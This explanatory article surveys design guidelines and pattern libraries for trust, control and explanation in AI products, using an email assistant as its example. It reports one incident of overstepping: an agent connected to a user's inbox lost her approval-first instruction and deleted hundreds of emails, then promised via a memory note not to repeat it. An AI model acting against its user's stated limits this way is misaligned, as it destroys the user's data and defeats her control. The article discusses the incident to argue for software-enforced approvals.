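# Design patterns for human-AI interaction: trust, control and explanation in AI products

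## What an interaction pattern is and why AI products need their own

A human-AI interaction pattern is a reusable solution to a design problem that recurs across AI products whose systems can be wrong, such as how to show uncertainty or when to ask the user before acting. Each pattern describes the solution, when it fits and how it tends to go wrong.

An email assistant shows where the questions come from. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, offers a connector, software that links Claude to a user's Gmail account. According to Anthropic's support page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, as of late November 2026, a user can ask for a reply to an email, and Claude searches the mailbox, drafts the reply and can send it. By default, Claude asks for approval before sending. In Auto mode, Claude can send the email without asking unless an automatic check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic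 warns that the check can miss risky actions. Claude's responses cite the emails it used, with links to the originals where available.

Suppose a client emails to ask whether Thursday's delivery still stands, and an AI assistant drafts a confirmation. The user must judge whether the draft has the date right, which is a problem of trust. The user also needs a say in whether the email is sent, and some remedy if it was wrong, which is a problem of control. The problem of explanation is showing whether the date came from this week's thread or from one three months old. These problems depend on each other, because a link to the source email helps only if the user can check it before the reply is sent.

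When Anthropic let Claude send messages in August 2026, some users were alarmed. One user quoted in TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* feared that an invented detail would expose his costs or another client's intellectual property. According to the headline, Claude could send messages "without asking for permission", but the article noted that Claude asked by default.

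An assistant like this is an agent, an AI system that carries out many steps and uses tools to reach a goal a user has set. Chatbots, recommenders and autocompletion raise the same problems in milder forms.

### The parts of a pattern

A guideline is a short rule about what an interface should achieve. A catalogue is a published set of guidelines or patterns. Microsoft's catalogue, one of the best known, has 18 guidelines. Its HAX ("human-AI experience") Toolkit includes the *HAX Design Library*, a set of patterns for applying them. Guideline 2 reads "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", and the library lists three patterns under it. Pattern 2A matches the wording to the system's performance, 2B matches the precision of numbers to that performance, and 2C reports performance information directly. An email assistant could follow 2A by writing "this looks like the thread you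 mean", and 2C by stating how often it picks the wrong thread. Both would satisfy the guideline, but a user might react quite differently to each.

Microsoft's *Design patterns* explains that product teams had struggled to choose among the many ways of implementing a guideline, and that the patterns are meant to save them that work. There are patterns for eight of the 18 guidelines, and all follow the same six-part template. The table shows the template filled in for Pattern 10A, "Disambiguate before acting", which belongs to Guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt". The middle column summarizes Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, and the right-hand column applies it to the email assistant.

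| Part | Pattern 10A | In an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The system is uncertain what the user wants and what to do next. | "Reply to Anna" fits two open threads. |
| Solution | Get clarification from the user before acting. | Ask which thread before drafting. |
| When to use | The system can compute its own uncertainty and can list probable interpretations. | The assistant can tell a clear match from a near tie. |
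| How to use | Set the level of uncertainty that triggers a question. Ask directly or offer options, with the most probable first if the set is large and open. | Show both subject lines, the likelier one on top. |
| User benefits | The user states the intent before the system can make the error, and the feature stays useful at low confidence. | Anna gets an answer to the right question. |
| Common pitfalls | Questions interrupt the user, repeat endlessly, or offer options that are irrelevant or too alike. | The assistant asks before every reply, and the user stops reading the questions. |

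In the "how to use" entry, Microsoft advises teams to consider skipping the question when the system is confident enough, and to consider suppressing the feature when confidence is extremely low. Under this advice, the system asks only when its confidence falls between two thresholds, and someone has to decide where to set them. The pattern also requires a system that can compute its own uncertainty, which is hard to achieve.

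The template has no entry for evidence. Its "User benefits" entry describes what should follow from the solution. The page for Pattern 10A cites only one work, by Teevan, Adar and colleagues (2007), which is about repeat queries in Yahoo's search logs. A designer therefore gets a well-organised proposal, but the template does not show whether it works.

### Why AI strains older usability rules

Conventional software has had usability rules for decades, and most of them apply to AI products too. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019), the paper that introduced Microsoft's 18 guidelines, explains why AI features can violate two of these rules, consistency (keeping an interface's appearance and behaviour predictable) and error prevention (designing the interface to prevent mistakes).

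AI components work with probabilities, so differences that a user would never notice, such as a change in lighting or background noise, can alter the result. Two users may get different results for the same search because the engine personalises them. Behaviour also changes over time, as when an autocompletion system suggests different words for the same text after an update to its language model. Amershi and colleagues warned that such inconsistency confuses users, erodes their confidence and can lead them to abandon the product. Errors were also too common for designers to prevent reliably.

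Those examples predate today's chat assistants, but the same mechanism applies to them. A language model usually chooses each next word partly by chance, so the same request can produce two different drafts. A Send button that worked in testing will work the same way next month, but testing a hundred drafts only gives an estimate of how often later drafts will be wrong. A new model version makes that estimate out of date.

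Product settings also change. In August 2026, TechRadar reported that approval was the default for sending. By late November, Anthropic described approval as the default outside Auto mode. People who learned the product in the summer may have had to relearn it.

If designers cannot rule out errors, they have to make them easy to notice and fix. Five of Microsoft's 18 guidelines deal with what should happen when the system is wrong. Conventional interfaces need some of this too, since people press the wrong button, but AI products also make mistakes of their own, often in fluent prose that gives no sign of the error.

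### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the system's output: accept, change, check or ignore it. People's habits show why trust is a poor stand-in for reliance.

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students doubted the AI's competence but relied on it heavily because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them. One knew that AI makes mistakes and still used it "way more than I probably should". They trusted teaching assistants more but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. Self-reports from eight volunteers can show that people sometimes rely more on a source they trust less, but not how often this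 happens.

Large surveys suggest that many people use AI without trusting it. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers used or planned to use AI tools, yet 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 66% used AI with some regularity but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least one in five used it regularly without being willing to trust it. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports the same study's findings on AI at work, where 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% were making mistakes because of AI.

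Measuring trust is still somewhat useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a three-item trust scale by McGrath and colleagues whose scores predicted people's intention to rely on a system. But people may not act on their intentions, and the review concludes that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement. Usage logs are also limited. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of conversations show what users say next but reveal little about their beliefs or later decisions.

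The better target for a designer is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, such as sending the draft with the wrong delivery date. Underreliance is rejecting right output, such as throwing away a correct draft and writing the reply from scratch. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, that a user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well without ever telling right from wrong. If 95 drafts in 100 are correct, somebody who sends them all unread gets 95 good replies but overrelies on the system for the other five.

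### Felt control and effective control

Control can be divided similarly into felt control, a user's sense of being in charge, and effective control, the power to determine what the system does. For example, a user feels in control after typing "ask me first" into a chat, and has effective control over sending email if her email program will not send anything until she clicks. Norman (1994), in *How might people interact with agents*, asked for both a technical structure that guarantees that everything is under control and reassurance to the user that it is.

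Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had reassurance that an AI agent would wait for her approval, but no guarantee. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts that in February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. The agent compressed its history to make room and lost her instruction in the process. It then deleted hundreds of emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

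Both the story and the diagnosis come from Yue, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the event as reported. Her explanation is plausible, and it identifies the weak point, which is that the instruction was text in a conversation and lasted only as long as that text did. A permission that the surrounding software checks before each action does not depend on what is in the model's context. Claude's Gmail connector has a permission for each tool. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, tools that only read start at "Always allow", and those that write or delete start at "Needs approval". Yue also admitted that the weeks of success had made her overconfident. Those successes were on easy cases and had not given her any more control.

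### Interface and model behaviour

Designers can build a pattern into the interface, as a button, label or permission setting, or into the model's behaviour, by training or instructing the model to hedge, ask a question or decline a request. Pattern 10A works either way. The assistant can display two subject lines to choose from, or write "Do you mean the invoice or the site visit?" in the chat. Microsoft lists Copilot in Word, its AI writing assistant, as an example of the pattern. Because most patterns affect the interface, the data and the model, Microsoft recommends that interface designers, AI specialists, project managers and engineers work on them together.

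A permission setting acts the same way every time, but it covers only the actions its designers foresaw. A model can ask about an ambiguity nobody anticipated, but it may not ask about the same one the next time.

Users do not see the difference between what the assistant writes and what the product enforces. If the assistant writes that it will check before sending anything, and Auto mode is on, most people will take that as a promise by the product. After the deletions, for example, OpenClaw apologised, said it had saved a hard rule to get explicit approval first, and added that it would not happen again. The new rule was a note in the agent's memory, much the same kind of safeguard as the one that had just failed.

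### From Norman's agents to today's

These problems predate language models. In 1994 Norman imagined agents that would rank a person's mail and answer it. He warned of inflated expectations, and wanted users to be sure that agents would do nothing expensive or unwanted without explicit permission and that users could trace and undo whatever the agents had done. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out 12 principles for combining automation with direct control by the user. His test case was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook that read an opened email, estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment, and on that basis acted, asked or waited. Höök (2000), in *Steps to take before intelligent user interfaces become real*, found that the field still needed better usability principles. Large companies collected such principles into catalogues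 in 2019, when Google published its People + AI Guidebook and Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft condensed 168 candidate recommendations into 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to Horvitz's principles. Some of the advice was by then two decades old, and the systems it described mostly made suggestions. When LookOut guessed wrong, the user had to close an unwanted calendar window, but an email agent that guesses wrong in 2026 may already have sent its reply to a client.

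## Choosing a catalogue: the main guideline sets and pattern libraries

None of the main catalogues covers everything an email assistant does when it searches a mailbox, writes a draft and sends it. Microsoft and Google published theirs in 2019, when most AI features ranked, recommended or predicted things. IBM followed in 2024 with principles for systems that write text or make images, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University added a set for agents in June 2026. A team will usually need to start from one catalogue and borrow a few rules from others.

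### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

Amershi and colleagues arranged their guidelines by when they matter to the user. The right-hand column applies each one to the email assistant.

| Stage | Guideline | In an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Make clear what the system can do | List the tasks it can handle, such as finding, drafting and sending. |
| | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Tell users that it sometimes picks the wrong thread. |
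| During interaction | 3. Time services based on context | Hold suggestions back while the user is typing. |
| | 4. Show contextually relevant information | Put the client's last message beside the draft. |
| | 5. Match relevant social norms | Write more formally to a client than to a colleague. |
| | 6. Mitigate social biases | Avoid assuming that "Dr Lee" is a man. |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation | Let the user request a draft when none appears. |
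| | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Let the user close an unwanted draft with one click. |
| | 9. Support efficient correction | Let the user change the date directly in the draft. |
| | 10. Scope services when in doubt | Ask which of Anna's two threads to answer. |
| | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Link the delivery date to the email it came from. |
| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions | Understand "send Ben the same thing" a minute later. |
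| | 13. Learn from user behavior | Pick up the user's usual sign-off. |
| | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Keep the usual tone after a single unusual edit. |
| | 15. Encourage granular feedback | Let the user mark one sentence as wrong. |
| | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Explain that muting a sender will stop drafts to that person. |
| | 17. Provide global controls | Offer a setting for which folders it may read. |
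| | 18. Notify users about changes | Announce that it can now send as well as draft. |

The guidelines fit almost any product in which AI makes suggestions or carries out small tasks. Ten of them have no patterns. For these, the HAX Design Library has examples from real products, but a team has to work out its own solution. Microsoft recommends looking at the patterns while defining requirements or building the first prototypes.

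For an email assistant, the biggest gap is that none of the 18 guidelines requires the user's approval before an action that the user cannot undo. An assistant that is confident about the wrong thread can send the reply without asking and still comply with Guideline 10, although Guideline 17 might let a cautious user switch sending off.

### Google's People + AI Guidebook

The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), by Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, is closer to a handbook for a whole project. Google PAIR's *Chapters* (2019) summarises its six chapters. The first covers user needs and defining success, and the second covers collecting and evaluating data. The other four cover mental models (users' ideas of how the system works), explanation and trust, feedback and control, and errors. Each chapter has a worksheet for the project team to fill in.

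The second edition, published in May 2021, added design patterns. Czerna (2026) counts 23 of them in *The rulebook for designing AI experiences* and notes that Google groups them under questions a product team would ask, such as how to introduce users to a new AI feature.

One pattern deals with whether to use AI at all. Google's training exercise *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook* advises that a simple rule may be better than AI when predictability is important, when people need complete transparency, or when they do not want a task automated. Following this advice, an email assistant could use a model to write the draft and a simple rule to block sending until the user approves.

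Google has revised the Guidebook since 2021. At Google's 2024 developer conference, the session *People-centered AI* presented it as "recently updated" and offered advice on generative AI. Design Principles FTW, a site that collects design principles, reproduces five newer ones in *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025). The most relevant to agents is to design for the appropriate level of user autonomy. This means knowing when users are willing to delegate a task, how they can steer it, and when to leave it to them entirely. The other four concern real-world behaviour, safety, user feedback and making AI helpful. All five are broad, so a team would still need patterns to apply them.

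### IBM's six principles for generative AI

Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) argued in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* that existing guidelines, including Microsoft's and Google's, focused mainly on systems that sort content, such as spam filters. An assistant that drafts replies, by contrast, produces new text, which may differ each time. Google's advice on labelling data, for example, may be irrelevant to a team that builds on a ready-trained model.

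The IBM team proposed six principles, with four strategies for each. Three of them update older concerns: designing responsibly, helping users form an accurate mental model, and supporting appropriate trust and reliance. To support appropriate reliance, for instance, a team can show the source material behind an output or add friction, a step that slows users down before an important decision. The other three principles address problems specific to generative AI:

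- **Design for generative variability.** Offer several outputs, point out how they differ, and keep earlier ones within reach. The email assistant could show a firm reply and a friendly one, with the differences highlighted.
- **Design for co-creation.** Help the user write a good request, provide controls that suit the task, and let both the user and the system edit the result. The user might fix the first paragraph by hand and ask the assistant to shorten the second.
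- **Design for imperfection.** Warn the user about likely flaws and offer ways to fix them. The assistant could highlight a date that it cannot find anywhere in the thread.

Besides factual errors, imperfection includes mismatches between what people mean, what they type and what they get, such as when a user asks for a short reply and gets one that sounds rude. Weisz and colleagues expected these mismatches to continue even if models stopped making factual mistakes, so this principle will still apply to better models.

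How to apply the principles depends on the user's goal. Weisz and colleagues distinguish optimisation, in which the user wants one output that meets certain criteria, from exploration, in which the user wants to see possibilities. Five subject lines for a newsletter are useful to someone exploring, but five drafts of a reply about Thursday's delivery, each with a different date, would only give the user more to check.

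### Fourteen principles for agents

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, kept Microsoft's four stages but wrote for systems that work over many steps and many sessions. Their 14 principles are:

- **Initially:** set accurate expectations, match the agent's human likeness to the task, and make clear what relationship it offers, such as assistant or companion.
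- **During interaction:** negotiate control, make the agent's intentions visible, use social cues such as warmth with care, and limit unrequested interruptions.
- **Over time:** adapt to the user's current state, remember goals and values, prevent unhealthy dependency, and behave consistently.
- **When things go wrong:** share the work of repair, fit the recovery to the type of failure, and combine an explanation with an acknowledgement of the mistake.

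Four of these go well beyond Microsoft's list. The first is negotiated control. Microsoft's Guideline 17 recommends giving users settings, while Zhu and colleagues say the agent's autonomy should change with the risk and phase of the task, and users should be able to override it at any point. For example, the email assistant could search freely but return control to the user before sending.

Memory of the user's goals is another addition. Guidelines 12 and 13 cover recent interactions and past behaviour, but behaviour can conflict with goals. An assistant might learn that a user always accepts Friday meetings, when she has been trying for months to keep Fridays free. If it remembered her goal, it could suggest Monday instead.

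None of the 18 guidelines covers preventing unhealthy dependency. Zhu and colleagues would remove features that encourage it, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and exaggerated claims about what the agent can do. A companion app needs this rule from the first day, but it is less urgent for an email assistant.

Shared repair extends Guideline 9, which is to make the system easy for users to correct. Zhu and colleagues want the agent to help with the correction, for example by identifying which part of a request was unclear and asking the user to rephrase only that part. The evidence for shared repair comes mainly from one study of user preferences.

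None of the 14 principles mentions undo, and the set has no detailed patterns. Zhu and colleagues accept that principles alone are not enough, and suggest turning shared control into a test of whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect the agent. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails failed that test because she could not stop it from her phone.

### Practitioner libraries for agents

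Practitioners have written more concrete advice for agents, though with less research behind it. Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, a February 2026 article in *Smashing Magazine*, draws on his work as a user-experience researcher and describes six patterns:

- An **intent preview** shows the agent's plan and lets the user proceed, edit it or take over.
- An **autonomy dial** sets how independently the agent may act on each type of task.
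- An **explainable rationale** gives a short reason for an action.
- A **confidence signal** shows how sure the agent is.
- An **action audit** lists what the agent has done, with an undo button where possible.
- An **escalation pathway** passes unclear cases to the user or another person.

Yocco calls the preview non-negotiable for any action that is irreversible, involves money or shares information with others. Emailing a client meets at least two of those conditions. Yocco's rule fills the gap in Microsoft's list, because the agent has to ask even when it is confident.

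His numerical targets deserve less weight. He wants users to accept more than 85% of plans unedited and says this benchmark is based on industry standards, but he cites no study. Users who click "Proceed" without reading the plan would also count toward that target.

SAP's *AI and Joule Design* is the design system of a business software company. It includes guidance on generative features and agents, and is most useful to teams building for SAP products.

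### Guidance for particular platforms and fields

Apple's current advice is the generative AI section of its Human Interface Guidelines, the design manual for apps on its devices. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), an Apple session for developers, covers prompts, safety and testing for the on-device language model and lists that section as a resource. Apple published an earlier set of guidelines, on machine learning, in 2019. In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) counted 59 guidelines in that set, some on the information a system takes in and the rest on the results it shows.

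*Survey on User Interface Design and Interactions for Generative AI Applications* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), written for the academic series *Foundations and Trends*, gives an overview of the options. It classifies the ways users guide a generative system, the layouts of its interface, and levels of engagement from passive to collaborative. A team could consult it when deciding whether to put its assistant in a separate chat or inside the email editor.

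*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a specialised library for healthcare. It identifies 15 kinds of information that an interface can show, such as the AI's confidence or similar past cases, and 12 patterns for presenting them. The "Patient vs Cohort" pattern charts a patient's predicted risk alongside predictions for comparable patients, because a clinician may not know whether a given score is high. Sheng and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen comparison group can introduce bias. They studied only tools for health professionals, so their patterns may not suit a symptom checker for the public.

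The table compares the catalogues. "Tested" here means only that people other than the reader have tried the rules or patterns in some way.

| Catalogue | Date | Unit | Best fit | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Amershi and colleagues | 2019 | 18 rules, with patterns for eight | Most AI features | Yes, by design practitioners |
| Google PAIR | 2019, revised since | Chapters, patterns and principles | Planning a product or training a model | No user study with the first edition |
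| IBM: Weisz and colleagues | 2024 | 6 principles, 24 strategies | Tools that generate text, images or code | Yes, by designers and two product teams |
| Zhu and colleagues | June 2026 | 14 principles | Agents | Early trial by three evaluators |
| Apple | 2025 | Platform rules | Apps for Apple devices | No data with the 2019 version |
| Luera and colleagues | November 2025 | Survey of patterns | Comparing interfaces for generative AI | Literature survey |
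| Sheng and colleagues | 2025 | 12 patterns | Tools for health professionals | Yes, in a workshop with 14 designers |
| Yocco | February 2026 | 6 patterns | Agents that act for a user | No test reported |

### Where the catalogues agree and conflict

Wright and colleagues sorted the 2019 guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple into 12 categories. All three companies gave extensive advice on errors. Microsoft devoted nearly 40% of its guidelines to users' expectations and mental models. Google wrote much more than the others about training data and the training process, and Apple focused more on details of the user's experience, such as offering several options. Only seven guidelines from the three companies concerned fairness, and many of those were vague.

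Czerna's more recent comparison covers IBM instead of Apple. She finds that Microsoft, Google and IBM all recommend that products make clear what the system can and cannot do, let users control and correct it, collect feedback, and fail gracefully. Zhu and colleagues also call for accurate expectations, user control and a way to recover from errors, so a team will find those three ideas in any of the four sets.

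Weisz and colleagues drew on both Microsoft's and Google's guidelines, and Zhu and colleagues refined theirs against Microsoft's. The agreement between the guideline sets therefore shows that designers keep finding these rules sensible, which is weaker evidence than several teams reaching them separately. Czerna takes the agreement as a sign that the shared ideas are fairly robust, on the grounds that the companies developed their frameworks independently.

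Other advice appears in only one or two catalogues. Google covers whether to use AI at all, IBM covers how to handle varied outputs, and Zhu and colleagues cover dependency. Fairness gets little coverage. Czerna cites research that compared Microsoft's and Google's advice with the European Union's ethics guidelines and found relatively little on discrimination or on social and environmental effects.

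The clearest conflict is over consistency. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2023), an earlier version of IBM's principles, accepts that varied output breaks the usual rule that a system should respond consistently, but calls that variety a "core strength". Zhu and colleagues tell designers to put consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy, because people can learn to work around predictable errors but not random ones.

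Both can be right about different parts of a product. An email assistant can vary its phrasing between drafts, but its rule for when it may send should never change. Putting consistency ahead of accuracy is still risky advice for email. If the assistant always took the date from the oldest message in a thread, an experienced user might learn to check the date, but a new user would send clients the wrong one.

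Microsoft and IBM also differ over explanations. Microsoft's Guideline 11 is to make clear why the system did what it did, while IBM's Weisz and colleagues suggest that this may matter less when the user only wants a good result. For example, few people need to know why an assistant ended an email with "Best wishes", but they do need to know where it found the delivery date.

### A worked choice for the email assistant

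The email assistant's team should begin with Microsoft's 18 guidelines. They cover the ordinary mistakes, such as answering the wrong thread, and some come with patterns the team can use directly. The scope of Zhu and colleagues' principles suits an agent better, but they offer less help with building one. The team should therefore add the two rules about control that Microsoft's list lacks.

The order should depend on how hard each mistake is to repair. Microsoft's *How to better design AI* describes research on a scheduling assistant in which users' acceptance depended on the type of error it tended to make, even when overall accuracy was the same. The researchers' explanation was the effort needed to deal with the error. A wrong email that has reached a client takes far more effort to put right than an unnecessary question, so rules about sending come first:

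1. **Preview every message before sending it** (Yocco). Show the recipient and the full text, and have the software block sending until the user approves. An instruction to the model is not enough, as Yue's case showed.
2. **Let the user take back control at any point** (Zhu and colleagues). Put a working stop button on every device from which the user can start a task.
3. **Scope services when in doubt** (Microsoft's Guideline 10). Ask which thread the user means before drafting, since a fluent reply to the wrong thread is easy to miss.
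4. **Make clear why the system did what it did** (Guideline 11). Link dates, prices and promises to the emails they came from, and leave the choice of words unexplained.
5. **Support efficient correction** (Guideline 9). Let the user fix the draft in place, because someone who has to start again may send a poor draft instead.
6. **Make clear how well the system can do what it can do** (Guideline 2). Name the tasks on which the assistant often fails, so that users know which drafts to read most carefully.

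Long-term memory and multiple drafts can wait for a later version. If the product could draft but not send, the first two rules would matter much less, and IBM's principles would be a better place to start.

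## How the catalogues were made and what their tests show

Microsoft calls the guidelines of Amershi and colleagues "evidence-based best practices" on its web page about them. Most of the evidence comes from designers who judged whether the guidelines made sense and from people who read about imaginary products. It gives good reason to think the guidelines are relevant, clear and popular, but it does not show that they help people catch an AI's mistakes. Still, Wright and colleagues found that, of the 2019 guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple, only Microsoft's came with an explicit account of how the team had developed and evaluated them.

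### From 168 candidate rules to 18 guidelines

Amershi and colleagues collected 168 candidate rules from AI products and company guidelines, public articles about designing AI, and research papers. Three team members sorted these into 35 concepts, and the team then removed 15. Some were too vague to design for, such as "build trust". Others applied to only one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or to software in general ("display output effectively").

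The team tested the remaining 20 rules by adapting heuristic evaluation, a method in which experts inspect an interface against a list of principles, without end users. They used it to find faults in the list rather than, as is usual, in the interface. Eleven team members chose 13 AI products or features in all and spent an hour looking for places where each one followed or broke a rule.

After the inspection, the team split rules that combined several requirements, so "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal" became Guidelines 7, 8 and 9. It merged overlapping rules, such as "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate", which became part of Guideline 10, on what to do when in doubt. It also dropped rules that nobody could observe in any of the products, including one to "be especially conservative in the beginning". Amershi and colleagues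 still considered that rule important, but thought it was for the people who build the model. For the same reason, they left out Horvitz's principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties before acting.

These choices made the guidelines easy to check on a screen, and they probably explain part of the gap in Microsoft's list for agents. The final list does not require a product to be conservative at first, for example by having a new email assistant ask before sending every message in its first month.

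### Forty-nine practitioners inspect 20 products

For the main test, the team used mailing lists at a large software company to recruit 49 people with experience designing or studying interfaces. They included researchers, designers and 11 interns from universities. Each one inspected an AI feature of a popular product they already knew, such as the importance filter in an email service. The 20 products, two of them Microsoft's, came from ten categories. For every guideline, participants decided whether it applied to the feature. If it did, they looked for examples and rated each one from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied".

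The final count was 785 responses: 313 applications of a guideline, 277 violations, 89 neutral examples and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. Participants found examples of every guideline in every category, except Guideline 10 in social networks and Guideline 14, on cautious updates, in activity trackers.

Amershi and colleagues counted both applications and violations as evidence that a guideline was relevant, so 590 of the 785 responses supported the list. This is partly reasonable, because a missing explanation can show where one would help. But a violation means only that an evaluator thought the product should have followed the guideline, and nobody checked whether the product's users were worse off.

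Some participants had ticked "does not apply" when they could not find an example. The researchers removed 73 of these responses and reclassified 20 others as violations. Without those changes, the "does not apply" count would have been about 200. The comments they quote make the changes look reasonable, but the result depends on the changes.

The study is more informative about where products fell short. Guideline 11, on explaining why the system did what it did, was among the guidelines with the most violations and the fewest "does not apply" responses. One participant complained that a navigation app always called its suggestion the "best route" without giving the criteria. Guideline 2, on making clear how well the system works, and Guideline 17, on global controls, were also widely relevant and often violated.

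Participants found Guidelines 5 and 6, on social norms and biases, the least clear, and they disagreed about how to apply them. One thought a navigation app could not be biased unless users were "biased against fastest route". Another pointed out that users could not set their walking speed, so the app treated everyone as healthy. A single inspector could easily miss such a problem, and Amershi and colleagues recommend a diverse group. Inspectors also need time, since some participants said they could not judge Guidelines 10 and 14 in a single session because they could not tell when the system was uncertain or how it would change.

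After the study, the team reworded nine guidelines and asked 11 experts from the same company to compare the old and new versions. The experts preferred the new wording for all except Guideline 15, on granular feedback. The team kept the new wording for that one too because it was easier to tell apart from Guideline 17. Five experts still found it hard to distinguish Guideline 1, on what the system can do, from Guideline 2, on how well it can do it.

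### What people prefer when they read about a product

In a factorial survey, people rate short written scenarios whose details the researchers vary systematically. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, used this method to test how each of Microsoft's guidelines affects people's opinion of a product. Two of the four researchers had helped write the guidelines.

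The researchers ran 18 separate studies, one for each guideline. Every participant read about two imaginary products, Kelso and Ione, which differed only in whether they followed the guideline. For Guideline 1, both products coached people on their presentations. One listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, while the other offered only to "help you improve your presentation style". Some participants read that both products worked well most of the time, and others read that both worked well only sometimes. Participants rated each product on how it would make them feel, how much they would trust it and how good it seemed. Then they chose one and explained why.

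Li and colleagues collected 1,300 responses from US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two of the 18 studies failed. In the other 16 studies, 904 (87%) of the 1,043 participants who passed an attention check preferred the product that followed the guideline.

Li and colleagues measured how much each guideline changed the ratings using generalized eta squared, an effect size that estimates what share of the variation in ratings comes from following or violating the guideline. Ratings of control, for example, also vary because some people feel in control more easily than others. A value of 0.32 means that the guideline accounts for about 32% of the variation. Li and colleagues treated values from 0.02 as small, from 0.13 as medium and from 0.26 as large, and disregarded anything below 0.02.

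| Guideline | What the product that followed it did | Preferred that product | Effect on one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Support efficient correction | Let users edit a suggested slide layout | 56 of 60 | Feeling in control: 0.32 (large) |
| 6. Mitigate social biases | Showed varied people in image searches for doctors and CEOs | 64 of 68 | Trust: 0.30 (large) |
| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Offered an explanation of suggested charts | 64 of 65 | Trust: 0.14 (medium) |
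| 17. Provide global controls | Let users mark contacts as important | 58 of 65 | Feeling in control: 0.10 (small) |
| 12. Remember recent interactions | Listed recent files when users attached one to an email | 60 of 69 | Usefulness: 0.02 (small) |
| 4. Show contextually relevant information | Defined acronyms as the user's workplace uses them | 40 of 66 | None above 0.02 |

For Guideline 12, 87% of participants preferred the product with the list of recent files, although the list hardly changed their ratings. When two products are otherwise identical, even a slight convenience can lead most people to choose the same one.

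The figures are not a sound basis for ranking the guidelines, because each study used a different scenario. Guideline 9 may have done better than Guideline 17 only because participants found it easier to imagine being unable to fix a slide than having an email land in the wrong folder.

The study of Guideline 2 failed because most participants missed the difference it was meant to test. One product introduced its slide designs with "Here are designs you might like", and the other with "Here are designs you will like". Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the descriptions apart. Another 20 spotted the different word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. One cautious word may therefore not be enough to convey doubt to users.

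For Guideline 16, on conveying the consequences of user actions, one product displayed a message after the user clicked Like or Dislike. In the other, which was meant to violate the guideline, the button briefly changed colour. Most participants took the colour change as feedback too, and 17 preferred it to the message. Pilot tests with five people per scenario had not revealed either problem.

Participants disagreed about Guideline 4. One product followed it by showing only the definitions of an acronym that were relevant to the user's workplace and document, while the other always showed a standard list from a popular dictionary. Twenty-six of the 66 participants preferred the standard list. Eleven of them found the tailored version too limiting, six worried about trust or errors, and four worried about privacy. An email assistant that shows only the messages it selects as relevant could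 raise the same objections.

The most troubling result came from the study of Guideline 11. All but one of the 65 participants preferred the product that offered an explanation, and the offer had a medium effect on trust. But participants were told only that an explanation was available and never saw one, so they couldn't judge whether it was correct or useful. Li and colleagues worried that people might trust a system merely because it has an explanation, however uninformative. The gain in trust was also greater when the product worked less well, although this difference was below their threshold for a small effect.

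Two other comments suggest that a feature people like can make them less careful, and that leaving a feature out can make them more careful, though each comment came from only one participant. In the study of Guideline 5, on social norms, some people preferred a writing tool that told them bluntly "You made a mistake." One said that its confident tone "makes me trust it more than I trust myself". In the study of Guideline 17, one participant preferred the email product without the contact setting, expecting it to fail and planning to watch it "more closely".

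Li and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys have limits. Reading that a product sometimes makes mistakes is very different from sending a client the wrong date because of one. Earlier research had found that attitudes in factorial surveys can predict behaviour, but Li and colleagues wanted evidence that this also holds for people using computers. Their participants also viewed AI more favourably than the American public did, and about 82% supported its development.

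The method is still useful for comparing designs before anyone builds them. Li and colleagues recruited 72 to 74 people for each study and paid them $5 each, so a similar test would cost about $360, plus screening and platform fees. The email assistant's team could use such a test to check whether people notice a warning or understand a setting, but not whether they heed the warning when they are busy.

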